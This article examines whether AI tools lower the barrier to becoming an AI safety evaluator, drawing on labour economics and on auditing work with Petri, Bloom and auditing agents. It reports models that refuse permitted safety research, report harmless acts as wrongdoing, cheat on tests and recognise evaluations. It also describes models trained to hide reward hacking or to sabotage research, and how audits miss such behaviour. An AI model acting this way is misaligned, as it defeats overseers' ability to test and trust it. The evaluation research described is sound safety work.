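# Will AI lower the expertise barrier to becoming an AI safety evaluator?

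## What AI safety evaluators do and what makes the work hard to enter

AI safety evaluators assess whether AI systems are safe. They test what a system can do, watch how it behaves when it has a chance to behave badly, and check its developer's claims about it. Developers and governments use the findings to decide whether to release a model and what safeguards it needs. The occupation is young. METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*, a 2026 job advertisement from a nonprofit in Berkeley, dates the first independent safety evaluations to 2022, when METR worked informally with the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI. AI tools now do part of the work. Whether they make the occupation easier or harder to enter depends on what evaluators do and what keeps other people out.

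Evaluators fill three roles, and one person often fills more than one. A red-teamer probes a system as an adversary would, to find harmful behaviour before others do. The *Misuse Red Team* at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) attacks the safeguards on the most capable models and tells the developers which attacks succeeded. An auditor checks a developer's system, practices or safety claims against evidence and reports a finding, as METR does when it reviews a company's own analysis of its risks. An alignment researcher studies how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, and how to tell whether they do. Anthropic recruits alignment researchers to build and run experiments aimed at understanding and steering model behaviour.

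Developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind employ evaluators. Governments do too, through AISI and, in the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). METR and Apollo Research, in London, supply independent evaluators, who come from outside the developer and can report findings it dislikes, though some now do their testing inside the companies.

### One evaluation from start to finish

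*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluation in enough detail to follow. The team tested OpenAI's GPT-5 and three versions of Anthropic's Claude, including a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5.

An evaluator first has to choose a threat, and *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) recommends basing that choice on the decision the result will inform. The evaluator then defines a concrete scenario, the capability that would make the critical difference to an attacker, and the level at which that capability becomes dangerous. In the paper's example, an official worries that software developers employed at power plants and similar sites could use AI to attack their own workplace. These developers can already program, so the official would learn little from a test of the model's general programming skill.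 A better test is whether the model can help them move from one computer to the next inside the network. The capability becomes dangerous when the model can help them do this without standard security software noticing.

Souly and colleagues chose a different threat, an AI model that works as a research assistant inside an AI company and quietly sabotages safety research. Companies already use models for research, and the sabotage could be hard to detect.

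The team then designed scenarios in which the model under test, the "target", had to change, improve or monitor an AI model. They varied the purpose of the research (for example, making models less inclined to preserve themselves, or just better at mathematics), the research method, whether the model being changed was the target itself, and whether the target worked alone or with a user. Varying these separately let the team see which of them drove the behaviour. For each scenario, they also had to write down what good work and sabotage would look like, since bad research is not always sabotaged.

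The team then built a realistic environment, because a target that detects a test may behave better than it otherwise would. They started from Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI model simulates both the human user and the computer's responses to the target. By default, Petri often produced implausible scenes, with suspiciously convenient tools and fake-looking output. So the team inspected the traffic between Anthropic's servers and its coding assistant, Claude Code, and reproduced the assistant's tools and usual behavior closely enough to pass for a version that Anthropic might use internally.

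An auditing agent, an AI system that plans and runs tests on another AI system (the target), carried out the conversations. It often rewound a conversation and tried a different approach when the target refused or said the situation looked like a test. Rewinding makes it hard to count how often the target recognised a test, because it may voice suspicion in the first version of a conversation but not in the second. Souly and colleagues therefore reported three figures: one for the last version only, one for any version, and one averaged over all versions.

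Then someone has to read the transcripts, the full records of what the target wrote and did. The team used a judge model, an AI model that scores transcripts, and it flagged a small share as sabotage. People read a subset of the flagged transcripts and found that all of them had been flagged wrongly. In most cases, the target had given reasonable grounds for doing a task imperfectly.

Reading transcripts can also show that a score understates a model's ability. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* covers 6,390 attempts at hacking tasks, many with transcripts as long as a novel. One agent refused the task in 10% of its attempts, and an evaluator who saw only the success rate could have mistaken those refusals for a lack of skill. Models also cheat on tests, and CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes CAISI evaluators using AI tools to search transcripts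 for cheating.

Even if the transcripts are clean, the test may not have measured what it was meant to. Gekker and colleagues show how hard this is to determine when testing whether a model can discover security flaws. If the flaw appeared in the model's training data, the model may be reciting a solution from memory. If the model can search the web, it may look the flaw up. But removing web access makes the test unrealistic, because real attackers have it.

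The main doubt about the sabotage tests was whether the target models could tell they were being tested. The team showed models pairs of transcripts, one from a test and one from real use, and asked which was the test. To separate the effect of the environment from that of the task, they also ran ordinary jobs from AISI's own use of Claude Code through the test environment. On those jobs, the best model picked correctly only 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The models did much better on the sabotage scenarios, often citing how sensitive the situation was. So the environment was convincing, but the task still revealed that it was a test, which may be hard to avoid when the danger being tested only arises in unusual, high-stakes work.

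The last step is to write up the finding and defend it. The team found no sabotage, and claimed only "initial evidence" that the Opus 4.5 snapshot lacked the relevant tendencies. They warned that they had tried a limited set of scenarios and that a model might sabotage research only when highly confident of not being caught. They also found, without having set out to test for it, that two of the Claude models frequently refused to help with safety research. According to AISI's *(Alignment) Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, a job advertisement for the team behind the study, Anthropic then tested for this problem and fixed it in its next release. AISI has since repeated the exercise on newer models with 297 scenarios, and again found no spontaneous sabotage. AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* asks readers to treat the results with caution, partly because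 every model could reliably tell the test scenarios from real use when asked.

This work involved all three roles. The team set up temptations as red-teamers do and reported on a developer's product as auditors do. It also did alignment research, which here meant working out what a refusal or a half-finished task reveals about a model's aims.

### Three parts of the barrier

The expertise barrier is the knowledge, judgment and standing a person needs to do this work competently and be relied on. It helps to split this into three requirements: being able to do the tasks, recognizing when the result is wrong, and being hired and believed.

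The work is mostly engineering. METR wants people who can investigate unfamiliar systems and trace a fault from the logs. AISI requires at least a year of professional Python programming for its alignment team. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, examined 23 red-teaming resources and noted that people with limited coding skills have to use tools with ready-made interfaces, which may not fit the threat they care about. A doctor worried about bad medical advice can type questions into such a tool, but would need a programmer to build anything like AISI's simulated company.

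Evaluators also need to be able to tell when a result is wrong, which is harder to specify in a job advertisement. METR asks for people who "can spot bugs in transcripts" and, in its advertisement for *Member of Technical Staff, Research*, for researchers who "reliably notice important but subtle methodological limitations". Souly and colleagues needed this skill when they instructed an auditing agent to find misalignment. In scenarios meant to be harmless, the agent sometimes changed the task until it looked objectionable. For example, it turned a task about improving a model's mathematics into one about training models to solve homework problems instead of teaching, and some target models refused. Someone who only ran the tool and counted refusals would have reported a reluctance to do ordinary research, without noticing that the auditing agent had partly provoked it. The team noticed,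 removed the instruction and ran the scenarios again. Refusals fell for Claude Sonnet 4.5 but rose slightly for the Opus 4.5 snapshot, so the team's diagnosis was reasonable but incomplete.

Being hired and believed depends partly on skill and partly on how much of that skill other people can see. METR relies mainly on work tests, and its *Careers* page describes an in-person trial of about two days, which gives people without famous names on their CVs a chance. Elsewhere, reputation counts for more. MATS Research, which runs a fellowship for people entering AI safety, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and heard that the strongest signal is a recommendation from a trusted colleague who has worked with the candidate. AISI's alignment team wants applicants to have already completed a substantial safety research project on advanced models, which is hard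 to do without a position somewhere, and its recruits must pass security vetting.

Trust matters after hiring too. Outsiders could not rerun the sabotage tests on an unreleased snapshot of Opus 4.5, so a government that acts on the finding has to rely on the team's account of what was in the transcripts.

AI may lower one of these parts and leave another unchanged, or raise it. Even if a newcomer with a coding agent could rebuild AISI's test environment in an afternoon, they would still have to notice the homework problem, and readers would still need a reason to believe the report. If AI made it easy for many people to produce professional-looking reports, employers might rely more on personal recommendations, which would make it harder to get hired.

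### What people can write down, and what they learn by doing

Labour economists distinguish codified knowledge, which is written down in textbooks, papers or procedures, from tacit knowledge, which comes from practice and mentoring and is hard to write down. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a study of AI and employment in the United States, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use this distinction to compare occupations. They reason that current AI, because it has learned from an enormous amount of text, should be better at replacing codified knowledge.

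Evaluation work requires both procedures that can be written down and skills learned through practice. One example is elicitation, which means getting the best performance out of a model through better prompts, tools and repeated attempts. An evaluator who does this badly may report that a dangerous model is harmless. Good elicitation can improve performance as much as five to twenty times more training compute, according to research that AISI cites. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* calls the activity "part science, part craft". AISI put the scientific part into a checklist: set a baseline, run a pilot study, and keep test data out of the material used for development. For the more intuitive and creative parts, it relies on norms that its staff are still working out. A newcomer can read the checklist in an evening, but learning to recognise when a model could do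 better probably takes long experience with models that turned out to be more capable than they first appeared.

The line between the two kinds moves as people write more down. AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* turns habits of experienced evaluators into seven steps, with free software to carry them out.

That software also illustrates the difference between automation, where AI does a task in place of a person, and augmentation, where AI helps a person do it. The sabotage study used automation when its auditing agent played the part of the human user, since no person held those conversations. An AI scanner augments an evaluator's work when it picks out passages where a model may have refused and the evaluator reads them and decides whether it did. If the evaluator stops reading the passages and copies the scanner's count into the report, the task has become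 automated, perhaps without anyone having decided that it should be.

Much of the tacit knowledge in this field is called research taste, which is skill in choosing problems and experiments and in drawing the right conclusions from results. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) distinguishes it from implementation, which is writing and debugging code and running the experiment. AISI's Misuse Red Team divides its jobs in nearly the same way. Its research scientists typically choose the questions, design the experiments and are responsible for the conclusions, while its research engineers build the systems that make the experiments possible. People can move between the two roles.

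Deciding to run AISI's everyday coding jobs through the sabotage environment took taste in this sense. The coding was a small addition to what the team had already built, but without the idea nobody could have told whether the environment or the task was revealing that it was a test. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) point out in *TASTE* that a poor choice of research direction can waste a lot of time and money, and that experienced researchers often disagree about which proposal is better. A beginner therefore cannot just look up the right answer, and an employer cannot easily test for taste.

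### Two opposing answers

One view is that AI will open this work to many more people. The engineering keeps out doctors, lawyers, chemists and others who know a lot about particular harms, but AI can write code for them and explain it. AISI has released its testing software for free and, in June 2026, released parts of the research systems behind its evaluations, so a newcomer with an AI assistant starts with professional tools. There is also plenty of work to do. *From Scores to Process Evidence*, a 2026 ICML talk, starts from the problem that transcripts have grown too large for experts to review consistently. On this view, even tacit knowledge becomes easier to get, since a beginner can run twenty small evaluations in the time one used to take and learn from each.

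The opposing view is that AI removes the work that trains experts. Rerunning a published test on a new model, fixing a broken environment and reading the first few hundred transcripts are dull tasks that are fairly easy to automate, but they teach people what a broken test looks like. MATS Research reports from its interviews that experienced engineers get much more out of AI tools than junior ones, because they can see when AI-written code is badly designed, while juniors often accept it. The organisations interviewed expected to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years, and more people with research taste. MATS describes these as impressions, not measurements. Still, if employers act on such expectations, newcomers could find that entry-level jobs have disappeared, even though the tools are free.

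The first view is mainly about doing the tasks and the second about learning to tell when the result is wrong, so they contradict each other less than they seem to. They do disagree about how people acquire that judgment. If directing AI tools and checking their output teaches it as well as the old junior work did, losing that work does little harm. If people learn it mainly by doing those tasks badly themselves, with a senior colleague who has time to correct them, the field could gain many beginners and still run short of experts.

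## Why automating part of a job can raise or lower the skill it demands

Optimists expect AI to do the engineering that keeps newcomers out of evaluation, while pessimists expect it to do the simple work that trains them. Economists have studied a similar question about computers, and the answer depends on which tasks the machines take over as well as how many. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) starts with two American clerical jobs. Accounting clerks recorded transactions and reconciled bank statements. Inventory clerks checked stock, compiled inventories and worked out prices. Computers took over much of the rule-following work in both jobs, but the two fared differently.

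Between 1980 and 2018, the average hourly pay of accounting clerks, adjusted for inflation, rose 39%, from $13.07 to $18.17, while their number fell 32%, from 1.62 million to 1.11 million. Over the same period, inventory clerks' pay fell 13%, from $14.30 to $12.43, while their number rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million.

According to Autor and Thompson (2026) in *Beyond Job Displacement*, whether automation raises or lowers the skill a job demands depends on which tasks remain. Software took over filing and basic arithmetic from accounting clerks, leaving them with the complicated reconciliations. Fewer people could do the job, and those who could earned more. Scanners and inventory systems took over the difficult tracking and pricing from inventory clerks, leaving them to count and stock goods, which most adults can do. Thompson says in MIT Sloan's *A new look at how automation changes the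 value of labor* that satellite navigation likewise replaced taxi drivers' knowledge of local streets, and that there are now many more drivers on lower pay.

### A job as a bundle of tasks

The explanation rests on two assumptions. The first is that a person can do every task at or below their own level of expertise and none above it. The second is that whoever holds a job must do all of its tasks that machines don't. Autor and Thompson give the example of expense claims, which no profession consists of but which are hard to split off from a job because only the traveller knows the reason for each expense. Evaluation tasks are also hard to separate, since a person who hasn't read the transcripts will struggle to judge whether the test was valid.

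If both assumptions hold, who can enter a job depends on its hardest remaining task. In Autor and Thompson's notation, a job's hardest task has difficulty φ, and machines can do all specialist tasks up to difficulty I. A person with expertise e can do the job if either they or a machine can do that hardest task, which means φ ≤ max(e, I). Each job also includes some generic work, such as greeting customers, which in the model anyone can do but machines can't.

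As machines take over tasks closer to a job's hardest one, the people in the job become more productive and earn more, and nobody new can enter. When machines can do the hardest task too, the barrier disappears, people move in from less skilled work, and pay drops abruptly to the unskilled level. So rising pay for experts doesn't guarantee that the next advance will help them too.

The same task can also be easy for one worker and the main skill of another. Autor and Thompson expect AI coding tools to free senior software engineers for design work while taking over the basic programming that was junior engineers' main contribution. They predict lower starting pay but possibly more jobs, as people who know what they want to build but lack deep technical skill enter the field. In the payroll records Brynjolfsson and colleagues have studied so far, employment of young workers in jobs exposed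 to AI has instead fallen behind.

### Testing the idea on four decades of data

To test the theory, Autor and Thompson rated the difficulty of thousands of tasks from the wording of official job descriptions. Specialists use technical words because they save time with people who know them. Economists, for example, say "elasticity" to each other but would use a whole phrase with a stranger. A word therefore suggests expertise if it is rare and mostly confined to one subject. On the index they used, "luminance" is almost 1,000 times less common than "color". "Pernicious" is rare too, but it appears in law, medicine and journalism, so it is weak evidence of expertise in any one field.

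They averaged the words in each task, then the tasks in each occupation. To find which tasks each occupation had lost, kept or gained, they compared government descriptions from 1977 and 2018, using a language model's numerical representations of meaning to match tasks whose wording had changed. File clerks, for example, lost the task of punching data onto cards and gained the task of entering it into computers.

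Across 303 occupations, a rise of one standard deviation in required expertise was associated with 18% higher wages. A rise of a tenth of a standard deviation was associated with about 5% lower employment, because fewer people can do harder work. Having 10% more tasks was associated with about 3% higher wages and 14% more employment, because employers want more people when a job involves more work.

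These are correlations, and something else might drive both the tasks and the pay. So Autor and Thompson also calculated how each occupation's expertise would have changed if it had lost all the routine tasks it had in 1977. Relative pay later rose where this calculation predicted more expertise and fell where it predicted less, which is good evidence for the part of the theory about wages.

The evidence on employment is weaker. In the full sample, the same calculation revealed almost nothing about it. Autor and Thompson found a clear effect only when they left out four occupations in which employment had collapsed, including telephone operators. These occupations break the model's assumption that every job contains some work no machine can do. Leaving them out is reasonable for understanding clerks, but telephone operators are a relevant warning for an occupation in which AI might do nearly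 everything. Autor and Thompson also acknowledge another possible reason for the decline in accounting clerks, that each clerk got so much more done that employers needed fewer.

The word index underrates difficult tasks that people describe in ordinary language, such as a physicist's task of devising procedures for the physical testing of materials. It also works poorly for managers, whose official duties include phrases like "improve efficiency". An evaluator's most difficult work would probably score below routine server configuration, because a task like "decide whether the test measures the right thing" contains no rare words.

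### An evaluator's week, with invented numbers

Suppose an evaluator works 40 hours a week on five tasks, each rated from 1 to 5 for expertise. The hours and ratings are invented. Ten hours go on writing probes (the prompts and scenarios that test a model) and ten on running the test environments, both rated 2. Ten go on reading transcripts, rated 3. Judging whether the test was valid takes five hours and defending the findings takes another five, and both rate a 5. Weighted by hours, the average is

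(10×2 + 10×2 + 10×3 + 5×5 + 5×5) / 40 = 3.0.

The table gives the result of handing different tasks to AI.

| Tasks AI takes over | Hours left | Average expertise | Hardest task left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 3.0 | 5 |
| Writing probes, running environments | 20 | 4.0 | 5 |
| Judging validity, defending findings | 30 | 2.33 | 3 |
| Judging validity only | 35 | 2.71 | 5 |
| Everything except reading transcripts | 10 | 3.0 | 3 |

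If AI writes the probes and runs the environments, the evaluator's job changes as the accounting clerk's did, and the hardest work goes from a quarter of the evaluator's time to half of the time that remains. If AI instead judges validity and defends the findings, the job changes as the inventory clerk's did, and many more people could do the remaining work.

A single hard task can keep the barrier to a job where it was even when the average expertise its tasks require falls. Autor and Thompson's theory is about the hardest task, but their data measure the average. If AI takes over only the judging of validity, the average falls to 2.71 and the job looks easier, but nobody new can do it because defending the findings still requires a 5.

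The single ladder also poorly describes some would-be evaluators, such as a doctor who can recognise bad medical advice but can't program. On the ladder, anyone who can do work rated 5 can also do work rated 2, so it has no place for this doctor. If AI handled the programming, the doctor might be able to become an evaluator even as the average difficulty of the job rose. This is the optimists' best argument, and making it requires a model with more than one kind of skill.

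### When people keep the task but need less skill

*Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage* (Althoff and Reichardt, 2026) presents a model with manual, mathematical, social, technical and verbal skills. It adds simplification to automation and augmentation as a third way technology can change a task. Augmentation, in the paper's narrower sense, makes everyone who does the task more productive by the same proportion. Simplification lowers the skill the task requires, so it helps the less skilled most.

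In the invented week, a tool that picks out suspicious passages might cut the rating for reading transcripts from 3 to 2. The average rating would fall to 2.75, but the hardest tasks would still be rated 5. A different tool might help people check a test for common flaws and answer objections, cutting the ratings for the two hardest tasks from 5 to 4. The average would again be 2.75, but people rated 4 could now do the job.

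In this model, someone who lacks the full skill for a task can still do it, but less productively, whereas in Autor and Thompson's model they cannot do it at all. The penalty grows with the square of the shortfall. In an earlier version of the paper, Althoff and Reichardt (2025) estimated from American wage histories that being one level short on a seven-level scale reduces productivity by about 4%. By the same formula, being three levels short reduces it by about a third. A gradual penalty seems plausible for work where a slightly less skilled employee produces slightly less. It fits judging a safety test less well, because an evaluator who misses one serious flaw may get the whole finding wrong.

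To apply the model to AI, Althoff and Reichardt asked several language models how AI would change each of 19,530 tasks under slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the moderate case, average wages rise by 28%, and the ratio of pay at the 90th percentile to pay at the 10th falls by 24%. Most of this narrowing comes from simplification, which lets less skilled workers compete for jobs that were closed to them. Those jobs gain workers, and their relative pay tends to fall, as it did for inventory clerks.

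The language models predicted some of the strongest simplification in writing, critical thinking and judgment, which would be very good news for aspiring evaluators if correct. But these were predictions, some from models as old as GPT-4o. Job advertisements provide some support. Before 2022, advertisements for occupations with more predicted simplification showed no unusual trend in specialist vocabulary. Afterwards they used less and less of it, and by early 2026 each standard deviation of predicted simplification was associated with a relative drop of 0.4 standard deviations in specialist vocabulary. Advertisements show what employers ask for, which may differ from what the work needs.

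Simplification can also reduce learning. People in the model learn more from tasks somewhat above their current level than from tasks that are far too hard or that they have already mastered. A beginner rated 2 learns from reading transcripts rated 3. If a tool lowers the task to a 2, the beginner can do it properly straight away but learns nothing more from it. When Althoff and Reichardt ran the earlier version of the model with simplification alone, the lost learning slightly outweighed the direct gain, and average wages fell by 3%.

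Less skilled workers have been slower to adopt AI, and when Althoff and Reichardt included the cost of adoption, the 28% gain in average wages shrank to 0.3%. The ratio of high to low pay still fell by 15%. Free evaluation software could similarly do little for the people who would benefit most.

### Autor's hope for people with some training

Autor (2024), in *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class*, argued that AI could spread expert work more widely. Earlier computers made information easy to get, which made the people who could act on it, such as doctors and lawyers, more valuable. AI can also help with the decision itself, so it could let more people take on work that these professions now reserve for themselves. Autor presents this as attainable but explicitly does not forecast it.

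Autor's main example predates AI. Nurse practitioners in the United States are registered nurses with an additional master's degree. They diagnose patients and prescribe drugs, which once only doctors could do. Their number nearly tripled between 2011 and 2022, to about 224,000. Better access to electronic patient records helped them make decisions, but Autor gives most of the credit to institutions. Nurses and doctors set up training programmes and a certification system, and won changes to the rules despite opposition from the doctors' main lobby.

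So the hope is for people who already have a foundation. Autor, who has no electrical training, imagines replacing the fuse box in his old house by following an online video, then finding partway through that his fuse box differs slightly from the one on screen. An electrician could adapt, but he would risk a shock or a fire. Even experts can use advice badly. Autor cites an experiment by Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues in which radiologists received predictions from an AI that was at least as accurate as nearly two-thirds of them. Their diagnoses didn't improve on the whole, because they often overruled the AI's confident predictions and followed its uncertain ones.

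In AI evaluation, the closest match to a nurse practitioner is probably someone who knows one kind of harm well, such as a security tester or a chemist, and could use AI for the programming. They would still need to learn how tests of AI systems go wrong. The AISI team with the homework problem was in much the same position as the householder whose fuse box differs from the video, except that its members knew enough to notice. If the nursing example is a guide, good tools won't be enough, and someone will also have to train these evaluators and persuade others to accept them.

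### How well this applies to AI evaluation

The computers that changed clerks' work followed explicit rules. Autor and Thompson point out that AI learns from examples and can pick up skills that nobody knows how to write down, so the hardest parts of a job are less protected from automation than they were. They developed their framework for machines that take over a few tasks at a time. The effect of automation can also change over time within one occupation. In Amazon's warehouses, software first removed much of the thinking from the work, and robots may now remove the physical labour and leave fewer, more technical jobs. The barrier to becoming an evaluator could likewise fall and later rise, or the reverse.

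AI may also automate easy and hard tasks together. In the last row of the table, it does everything except read transcripts. The average expertise required stays at 3.0, so it doesn't reflect that AI has taken over three-quarters of the work, including both tasks that needed an expert. *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI* (Freund and Mann, 2026) estimates that moderate exposure to AI automation benefits workers on average and high exposure harms them. The effects vary widely within an occupation because each worker's pay comes to depend more on their skill at the remaining tasks. An evaluator who is excellent at defending findings but mediocre at code could gain from the same tools that hurt a colleague with the opposite strengths.

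These studies rely heavily on wages as evidence, but wages are a poor guide in this field because grants fund much of the independent work and governments set their own evaluators' salaries. A shortage of people who can judge a test may therefore lead to unfilled posts or weak reports well before it raises pay. Autor and Thompson also assume that when a job's output gets cheaper, customers buy so much more of it that total spending rises. A funder with a fixed evaluation budget won't spend more. Evaluators may keep their jobs if cheaper testing leads to many more tests, but some will lose them if the funder only wants the same reports for less money.

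People may still need expertise in a task after a machine takes it over. The assumption that they won't is the one that fits worst. It is roughly true of a barcode scanner, but in AISI's sabotage study, people had to understand sabotage to recognise the judge model's false alarms. Suppose AI took over both of the hardest tasks in the invented week, while an expert still had to spend an hour checking its work. The average would fall to 2.42, and the job would still need someone rated 5.

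## Which parts of auditing and red teaming AI tools now carry out

The tasks AI now does determine whether evaluators' work is changing as accounting clerks' did or as inventory clerks' did. Anthropic released Petri, the open-source tool that AISI adapted for its sabotage study, in October 2025 and has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### An audit with Petri

An audit starts when a person writes a seed instruction, a description in ordinary language of the situation to test. For example, a seed might give the target model the role of an office assistant summarising documents for a meeting, with evidence of wrongdoing hidden in them.

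An auditing agent builds a scenario from the seed by inventing the company, writing the documents and creating the software tools that the target will seem to have. It then runs the conversation as in AISI's study, playing the user and the tools. Afterwards a judge model scores the transcript on qualities such as deception and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). A person reads the transcripts with the most worrying scores and often rewrites the seed and runs the audit again.

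Anthropic has compared doing this work by hand with using Petri. In both cases, a person forms a hypothesis, designs a scenario and revises it in light of the results. Without Petri, the researcher also has to build the environment, run the models, analyse the transcripts and add up the results. Petri does most of these extra tasks, which Anthropic says leaves only minutes of hands-on work for each idea.

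For Petri's first release, Anthropic tested 14 models with 111 seed instructions. When given a lot of freedom inside a fictional company, some models tried to report wrongdoing to outsiders. The researchers then varied the scenario and found that models sometimes tried to report plainly harmless acts, such as dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in sweets. The models may have been following a familiar plot more than weighing the harm. Petri ran the conversations, but the finding depended on the researchers' idea of making the crime harmless, which took research taste.

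*Petri 2.0* (Anthropic, 2026) mostly describes changes that address evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise a test, which also cast doubt on AISI's sabotage study. Anthropic added a classifier that checks each move by the auditing agent and sends implausible ones back for rewriting. People also revised the seeds, adding concrete names and places and moving the temptations to later in the conversation, where they looked less like bait. On Claude models, the revised seeds alone cut the rate of evaluation awareness by a median of 21.7%, the classifier alone by 37.2%, and the two together by 47.3%.

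Those figures count only suspicion that a model stated, and Anthropic doesn't know how much the changes reduced unstated suspicion. By reading transcripts, Anthropic also found that the extra realism hid the temptations too well for some targets, which never noticed them and so passed without being tested.

Version 2 also brought the number of seeds to 181. Anthropic says its researchers brainstorm ideas for seeds, drawing on real incidents and conversations with colleagues, and then try rough drafts on a few models. They drop drafts that are redundant or unclear about what they measure, and read the transcripts of the rest to see whether the auditing agent did what they intended. As with AISI's elicitation checklist, anyone can follow the procedure, but telling a good idea from a redundant one takes experience.

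Version 3 followed in May 2026, with an add-on called Dish. Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* explains that the target runs inside real software, with the instructions and tools it would have in actual use. Meridian Labs lists three supported coding assistants, including Claude Code. The AISI team in the sabotage study had to inspect network traffic to imitate Claude Code. AISI's red team has since helped build Dish, so an evaluator can now install a package instead.

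Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, an evaluation nonprofit, as Mitchell (2026) reported in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*. Anthropic wanted people to see Petri's results as neutral, which is harder when a developer owns the tool that tests its competitors. Evaluators who all use one tool still risk sharing its blind spots, whoever owns it.

### Measuring one behaviour with Bloom

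Petri is good for looking at many behaviours at once, but people have to supply the scenarios. Bloom, another tool from Anthropic, starts from a description of a single behaviour and writes the scenarios itself. One model uses the description and any examples to work out what the test should measure. Another invents the scenarios, a third plays them out with the target, and a judge model scores each conversation from 0 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears. The main result is the share of conversations that score at least 7.

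Anthropic used Bloom to build tests of four behaviours, including self-preservation and sabotage, and ran them on 16 models. Designing, refining and generating the tests took a few days. Bloom automates part of the scenario design that people do themselves when they use Petri, but someone still has to name the behaviour and look through samples until the test measures the behaviour they intended.

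The results depend on how well the judge model scores the transcripts. Anthropic's researchers scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models using the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two scorers rank the transcripts in the same order and around 0 when their rankings are unrelated. Claude Opus 4.1 reached 0.86 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 0.75, but GPT-5 reached only 0.47 and o4-mini 0.27. An evaluator who picked a judge without checking it could easily have picked a poor one.

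Forty transcripts is a small sample, and newer models may judge better. A high correlation also doesn't guarantee that Bloom correctly measures how common a behaviour is. If a judge ranked the transcripts perfectly but scored each one two points too high, more conversations would reach 7 and Bloom would overstate the behaviour's frequency. This is less worrying for Opus 4.1, which agreed with people especially well at the top and bottom of the scale.

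Anthropic also tested whether Bloom could distinguish ordinary models from versions instructed to behave oddly. It succeeded for nine of ten behaviours. The exception was self-promotion, but when people read the transcripts, they found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as much as the altered one. Bloom's scores were probably correct, but nobody could have known that from the scores alone.

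### How well auditing agents find hidden problems

Petri and Bloom both need someone to say roughly what to look for. Finding a problem that nobody suspects is harder, and so is measuring how well an auditor does it, since nobody knows what there was to find. To make this measurable, researchers plant a problem in a model and ask someone else to find it.

In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tried this with human auditors in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. AI systems called reward models often score a model's answers during training. The researchers trained a model on invented documents about 52 supposed quirks of reward models, such as giving recipes higher scores for including chocolate, even where it doesn't belong. They then trained it to exploit most of these quirks and to hide that it was doing so. The model developed a general aim of getting high scores from reward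 models, and exploited even quirks it had seen only in the documents.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this. Three had its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and its training data, and all three found the cause, in 1.5, 10 and 31 hours of researchers' time. The fastest team was one person using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can interpret. The fourth team came from outside Anthropic and could only send the model messages. It spent more than 70 hours without finding the cause. Even the successful teams followed false leads. Some auditors searched for coded messages in the atomic numbers and population figures that the model kept mentioning, but the model included these only because it expected reward models to score them highly.

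Four teams of different sizes and backgrounds are too few to separate the effects of skill and access. Still, a team that spent 70 hours without the training data did worse than one person who had the data for 90 minutes. Outside evaluators' apparent lack of expertise may partly be a lack of access.

Anthropic then gave the same puzzle to an AI investigator, one of three auditing agents it announced in July 2025. The agent could chat with the model, search its training data and examine its internal activity. It solved the puzzle in 13% of attempts, often failing because it stuck with an early idea. When Anthropic ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. The human teams with similar access had all succeeded. Anthropic had also used this puzzle while developing the agent, which may have raised the agent's success rate.

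The agent has one big advantage over people, which is that Anthropic can start it afresh as often as it likes, while a person can play the game only once before knowing the answer. This makes the agent useful for testing whether a new tool helps auditors.

The second agent builds tests for a behaviour that a researcher names. In 88% of runs, its test distinguished a model with the planted behaviour from one without it. Most of the failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours, which people would also be most likely to miss.

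The third is a red-teaming agent that holds hundreds of conversations in parallel without being told what to look for. It found seven of ten planted behaviours and also uncovered real ones that Anthropic described in its published assessment of Claude 4. It produces many possibly worrying transcripts, and a person then has to work out which ones matter.

These agents ran on models that are well over a year old, so their scores are weak evidence about the limits of today's models. The kind of mistake they made is more informative, and it appeared again in a larger test. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours such as flattery or a secret political loyalty. An investigator running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, got ten guesses per attempt and succeeded if any was right. It succeeded 35.5% of the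 time using only ordinary chat, and 58.0% with the best additional tool, which had a second model write many varied prompts.

Giving the agent summaries of Petri transcripts lowered its success rate slightly, to 30.9%. With the summaries, it identified one behaviour, giving in to users, much more often, in 41 of 64 attempts compared with 17 without them. But they seem to have distracted it from other behaviours. Its successes on one concerning animal welfare fell from 60 to 37. Petri's standard seeds concentrate on dramatic opportunities for sabotage and weren't designed to cover every behaviour on the list.

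Sheshadri and colleagues also found that tools that produced good evidence on their own often didn't help the agent. The agent sometimes hardly used them, sometimes couldn't tell the evidence from noise, and sometimes drew the wrong conclusion from the right evidence. A human beginner with good tools could fail in the same ways.

The test closest to a real audit used both a person and an agent. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage work at Anthropic, without training them to hide it, and added two harmless versions for comparison. They ran Anthropic's own version of Petri with its usual settings, producing about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 seeds. A researcher then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

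The auditing agent's scores and summary report exposed only one of the three. The researcher read some of the highest-scoring transcripts and classified all five models correctly. The judge model had almost always flagged the sabotage in individual transcripts, but the flags disappeared when the agent condensed thousands of transcripts into averages and a report. Scores for "bizarre" behaviour were a particularly good guide to which transcripts to read.

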